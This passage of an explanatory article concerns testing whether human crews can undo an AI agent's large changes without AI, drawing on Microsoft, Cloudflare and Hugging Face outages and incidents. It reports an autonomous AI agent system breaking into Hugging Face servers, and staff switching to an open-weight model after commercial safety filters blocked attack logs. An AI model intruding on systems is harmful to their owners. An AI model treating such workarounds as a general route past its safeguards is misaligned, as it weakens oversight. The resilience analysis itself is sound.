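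| The company adds services or many more records | The work may take longer | A new time estimate, then a rehearsal of the slowest phase |
| Accounts, permissions or consoles change | The crew may not be able to get in | A walkthrough by everyone on call |
| The agent gets a new model or new tools | Its plans may contain different hidden assumptions | A new random sample of plans |
| A permitted tool gains an AI feature | The next crew may depend on AI without noticing | A rehearsal with the feature off |
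| A third of the on-call staff are new, or a contractor changes | Most shifts now differ from the one that passed | A full test with a randomly drawn shift |
| The company shortens its RTO or RPO | The old result may miss the new limit | A comparison with the old result, then a test if it falls short |
| A real rollback fails or runs over time | Real failures outweigh successful drills | A full test after the repair |
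| A year passes | Skills fade, and small changes add up | A full test |

The thresholds in this table, such as a third of the staff, are judgments. The one-year limit has more support from existing practice, though not from measurements of how quickly rollback skills fade. DORA generally requires a test every year and after substantive changes. Advisera's *Article 40* gives a similar rule for certain smaller firms, which must test their backup and restore procedures at least once a year or with every major change to the continuity plan.

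US nuclear plants hold practice sessions for each fire brigade shift at least once a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that it may be impractical for every operating crew to demonstrate its manual actions that often. Crews can take turns demonstrating the more complex actions until all have done so, while regular training covers the simple ones. Repeat demonstrations also reveal changes in the plant, such as a blocked route to a valve. The invented company could rotate its shifts in the same way.

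These triggers are useful only if somebody notices the events. With each pass, the company can save the version of the script, the number of services and records, each account's permissions, the tools it allowed and the names of the crew. Every night, a fixed script could compare that list with the current system and mark the pass void if something important has changed. If the company later finds that a participant secretly used an AI during the test, it should correct the record to show that the team never passed.

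## What to do when people cannot pass

When a crew fails a human-only test, the company should find out why before it changes anything. Rewriting the backout plan won't help an engineer whose account can't edit the records, and training won't help four people who have to finish 30 person-hours of work in 4 hours.

After the timed test, an observer can often find out why the crew failed a step by giving them whatever they seemed to lack and asking them to repeat the step.

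| What the observer sees | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The crew carries on once somebody names the right snapshot | Unclear plan | Rewrite the step and try it on a new cold reader |
| The crew carries on with a borrowed account | Missing access | Give the on-call staff a working emergency account |
| The crew does every step correctly but runs out of time | Too much work | Make the change smaller or automate part of the rollback |
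| The crew has the facts, the access and enough time but does the wrong thing | Lost skill, or skill they never had | Practice on varied faults |

A crew can have several of these problems at once. If a locked account stops them after 20 minutes, nobody learns whether they could have done the harder steps, so the company has to repeat the whole test after it unlocks the account.

### Repairing the plan, the access and the skills

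Rewriting a plan usually takes a few hours. It makes the instructions clearer, but it doesn't reduce the number of records, and it won't improve the next plan unless the company changes what it asks the agent to write.

Better access takes longer to arrange, and every emergency route into a system is also another way in for an intruder. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products, so a failure of its network could lock out the engineers who had to repair it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built backup ways to authorize staff on 18 key services and wrote emergency scripts. Small teams practiced with them, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took part in a drill. Cloudflare gives no recovery times from before or after this work, so we can't tell how much it helped.

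To rebuild skills, the invented company can take some routine work back from the agent. If its engineers handled nine of the 45 routine faults each year, with four people on each fault, each of the 12 engineers would work on three. These repairs would take longer than the agent's, and customers would notice some of the delay. Routine faults also prepare people poorly for rare, difficult ones, so engineers would still need drills for those.

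### Making the change easier to undo

When people fail because there is too much to undo in time, the company can divide the change into batches small enough to undo by hand. In the 180-minute rehearsal, noticing the fault, deciding, gaining access and verifying took a total of 95 minutes. The pass rule's 135-minute target would therefore leave the crew 40 minutes to correct records. At 90 seconds a record, four people could correct 106 records in that time, so the agent could make its 1,200 changes in 12 batches of 100.

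The delay depends on how long the company waits between batches. If it waits a working day for complaints, a 20-minute change takes more than two weeks. Cloudflare waits much less because software monitors each stage and reverses it if something goes wrong. Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first, and it started more than 50 deployments of one system in a week. But a company that relied on such automation would have to test whether it works with every AI model off.

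Releasing a change in batches also doesn't help if nobody notices the fault until the last batch is out. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Microsoft released the change behind its November 2026 outage gradually over several weeks and still missed the defect.

Another option is to keep the old version running. The invented company could leave the original access records in place, have the agent write its changes to a copy, and use one setting to control which version all 40 services read. People could then switch back in minutes. The company would have to store both versions and write every new purchase to both, because otherwise switching back would lose those purchases. The agent could still damage both versions if it were able to edit the original too.

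Cloudflare's systems now keep using an old configuration file if they can't read the new one. That safeguard wouldn't have caught the fault at the invented company, because the agent's wrong records were readable.

A reserve also needs enough capacity. During Microsoft's outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to a second gateway and recovered before Exchange Online, IBTimes UK reports. But an earlier automatic switch by Teams had helped overload the gateway that Exchange Online used.

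### Using only procedures that people have tested

The invented company's agents write 200 backout plans a month, far more than people can rehearse. The company could limit what the plans may contain instead of testing them once they are written. It would keep a list of perhaps ten rollback procedures that on-call staff have completed without AI, such as restoring values from a saved list. The agent would choose one and fill in the names and values, and a fixed script would reject any plan with an unlisted step.

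Cloudflare did something similar for configuration changes. Releasing them gradually used to take each team a lot of work, so teams did it inconsistently. Teams can now add a type of change to a shared system called Snapstone, which releases changes of that type gradually, monitors them and rolls them back automatically. This is evidence that many kinds of change can share one method, but not that people could carry out that method by hand.

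Somebody has to maintain the list of tested procedures, and a useful change that the list doesn't cover will have to wait for a new procedure. An agent can also choose a tested procedure but enter the wrong snapshot, or combine two procedures that interfere with each other.

Once people have agreed on a rule, fixed scripts can replace some of the steps that need judgment. The invented company's script leaves 120 records for people to settle. Suppose a second script applies the payment-matching rule and settles 90 of those records. Four people could then finish the other 30 in about 11 minutes instead of 45. If monthly checks of the emergency accounts also cut the time to gain access from 25 minutes to 10, the whole rollback would take 131 minutes, just within the 135-minute target.

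The company would have to test the new script whenever the billing system changed. A mistake in the payment rule could also produce up to 90 wrong records, whereas a person working through them might notice something odd after the third.

### Containing the damage, or refusing the change

A crew that can't restore everything in 4 hours may still be able to stop the harm in that time. During an Azure outage in October 2025, Microsoft blocked all configuration changes and returned to the last version known to work. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that the outage lasted from 3:45 p.m. UTC until about midnight, partly because engineers brought systems back slowly to avoid overloading them. The block kept new changes from complicating the repair, but it didn't restore customers' service.

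Besides blocking changes, the invented company would need to decide what access to give affected customers. It could give them temporary access to everything they might have bought, or lock them out until somebody has checked their records. Temporary access is reasonable for a film library but could be disastrous for a payroll service, so the company has to choose in advance for each of the 40 services. Four people could then spend 7.5 hours correcting the 1,200 records by hand while most customers carried on working.

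This approach costs money when customers use things they haven't paid for, and a freeze on changes delays new purchases. The approach also can't undo a disclosure, such as a customer reading another company's payroll. If the company wants containment to count towards a pass, it should set separate time limits before the test for stopping the harm and for correcting every record. It should do this only if customers can tolerate the longer limit.

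The company can also refuse the change, but it then loses the benefits. Those could be very small for tidier access records and large for fixing a security hole. Refusing also leaves the existing system's faults in place and doesn't protect the company from changes its suppliers make.

### Microsoft's Code Red

Microsoft is trying several of these remedies at once. Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that the company issued a "Code Red", its most urgent kind of internal alert, after its November 2026 outage. The memos set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* adds that the program has five workstreams and names three themes: load shedding, dividing traffic by geography, and faster recovery.

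Load shedding means turning away some requests so the system can handle the rest. It would have been useful in November. Saunders, of the software consultancy Adaptavist, said in TechRadar's *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* that the growing queue of people trying to reconnect "actively damages the fix attempts".

Dividing traffic is meant to keep a failure small. Microsoft's final report concluded that its "regional failure zones are too large", as quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage*. The company plans to make the zones smaller, partition its gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

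Microsoft also plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret data about the health of its systems. This addresses a problem from November, when the data was scattered across several tools. But faster diagnosis alone can't meet the one-hour target, because customers waited almost 9 more hours after engineers had reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity.

The memos also include a goal for urgent security fixes. Jason Henderson, who leads the Microsoft 365 core group, wants them to reach every server within an hour of detection. He wrote that one recent urgent fix had taken five to six days, and that "we aren't here yet". This goal can conflict with another safety measure, releasing changes slowly, which gives engineers time to catch a bad change but also delays fixes for customers.

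Neither Mint nor Information Age reports how quickly Microsoft expects to recover if the new agents are unavailable, or whether engineers will practice without them. The outage also took down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Neither account covers whether the diagnostic agents rely on the same gateways and could therefore fail in the kind of incident they are meant to shorten. Even if Microsoft resolves every incident next year within an hour with the agents running, that won't show whether its engineers could do it alone.

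### Does the fallback have to be human?

Some people think the best backup for an AI is another AI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used AI to investigate after an autonomous AI agent system broke into some of its servers in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The company didn't time people doing the same job, but the claim is plausible. At 10 seconds an event, four people splitting the log would need almost 12 hours just to read it once.

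Staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that a company can download and run on its own machines. Hugging Face advises others to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a commercial model on real malicious material before depending on it.

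Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should use several models and also have fallback workflows and continuity plans. Traversal's *Site Reliability Engineering (SRE) Is Having Its Claude Code Moment* argues for much greater reliance on AI. Traversal sells AI for operations teams and wants to reach "self-driving production", in which a system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults on its own.

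In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie gives reasons for keeping people able to respond to incidents. He works on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running, so he may have to repair Claude while it is down. He uses Claude during incidents and considers it superhuman at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, it traced a rise in errors to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images, and then to some 4,000 accounts that looked like part of a fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

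But Claude kept misdiagnosing another kind of outage. When the servers lose a store of saved calculations, they have to repeat those calculations, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. Claude looked at the graph, concluded that demand had risen, and recommended more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times, and he thinks a new colleague would have believed Claude. He says AI can't yet replace the people on call, though he wouldn't be surprised if that changed.

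The value of a second provider depends on how often both fail together. If each is unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time. If one outage in ten also affects the other provider, both are down 0.1 percent of the time. That is still a tenth of the downtime with one provider, which is a good argument for buying a second.

A real case supports this argument. On 12 June 2026, new US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026). Anthropic said its other models were unaffected (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a customer could have switched to one of them without changing provider.

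A model can be running normally and still be unable to do the job, as Hugging Face found with the commercial models it tried. Providers can also fail together, as three did on 3 September when they had trouble at the same time. A local model would avoid both problems, but it needs suitable hardware, somebody to maintain it, and a working internal network and login system. Neither a second provider nor a local model removes the risk of bad advice, since two models can misread the same graph.

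The argument for relying on people has weaknesses too. Palcuie admits that engineers mistake coincidence for cause, and a whole team can depend on one expired account. He also worries that engineers who only approve an AI's rollback learn little from it. If he is right, people remain a useful reserve only if the company keeps paying for practice.

For most changes, a second AI is probably a faster backup than people, and people don't need to match its speed. For a change as large as the invented company's, people should at least be able to stop the agent and contain the damage. The company should also test the second AI by turning off the first, giving the second only the information it would have in a real failure, and timing the repair. Some of those tests should include a misleading clue.

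### When no team could finish in time

Suppose each of the 1,200 records needed 10 minutes of careful judgment and no script could help. The records alone would take 200 person-hours. With 95 minutes set aside for everything else, the company would need 83 people to finish within 4 hours, but it has 12 engineers. If all 12 worked without a break, the rollback would take more than 18 hours. Better training might save a minute per record, which wouldn't be nearly enough.

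If the company can't make the change smaller, keep the old version or contain the damage, it has to either refuse the change or rely on an AI to undo it. Relying on an AI can be reasonable if, for example, the change closes a security hole that intruders are already using, since 18 hours of wrong access may be the smaller danger.

The approver should then write down the consequence in words a customer would understand: "If we can't use an AI that night, some customers will have the wrong access for at least 18 hours." By signing, she accepts that the team can meet the 4-hour recovery time objective (RTO) only if an AI is available, has the permissions it needs and gives a correct answer. She should be the person responsible for the service, because an engineer who wants to finish the change may find the risk easier to accept.

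She also needs to estimate how often this might happen. The invented company makes two large changes a month, or 24 a year. If one in 50 goes wrong, it would need a large rollback about once every two years. If AI were unavailable only during unrelated outages, 1 percent of the time, a rollback would coincide with an outage about once in 200 years. But if the company suspended all its agents after half of the failed changes, it would face a rollback without AI about once every four years.

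These rates are invented, but they suggest that the company's decision to suspend its agents could matter far more than its provider's reliability. The approver should decide in advance whether a different agent may do the repair, what permissions it would have and who would supervise it. Otherwise, the four people on call will have to decide at 3 a.m. while customers are locked out.
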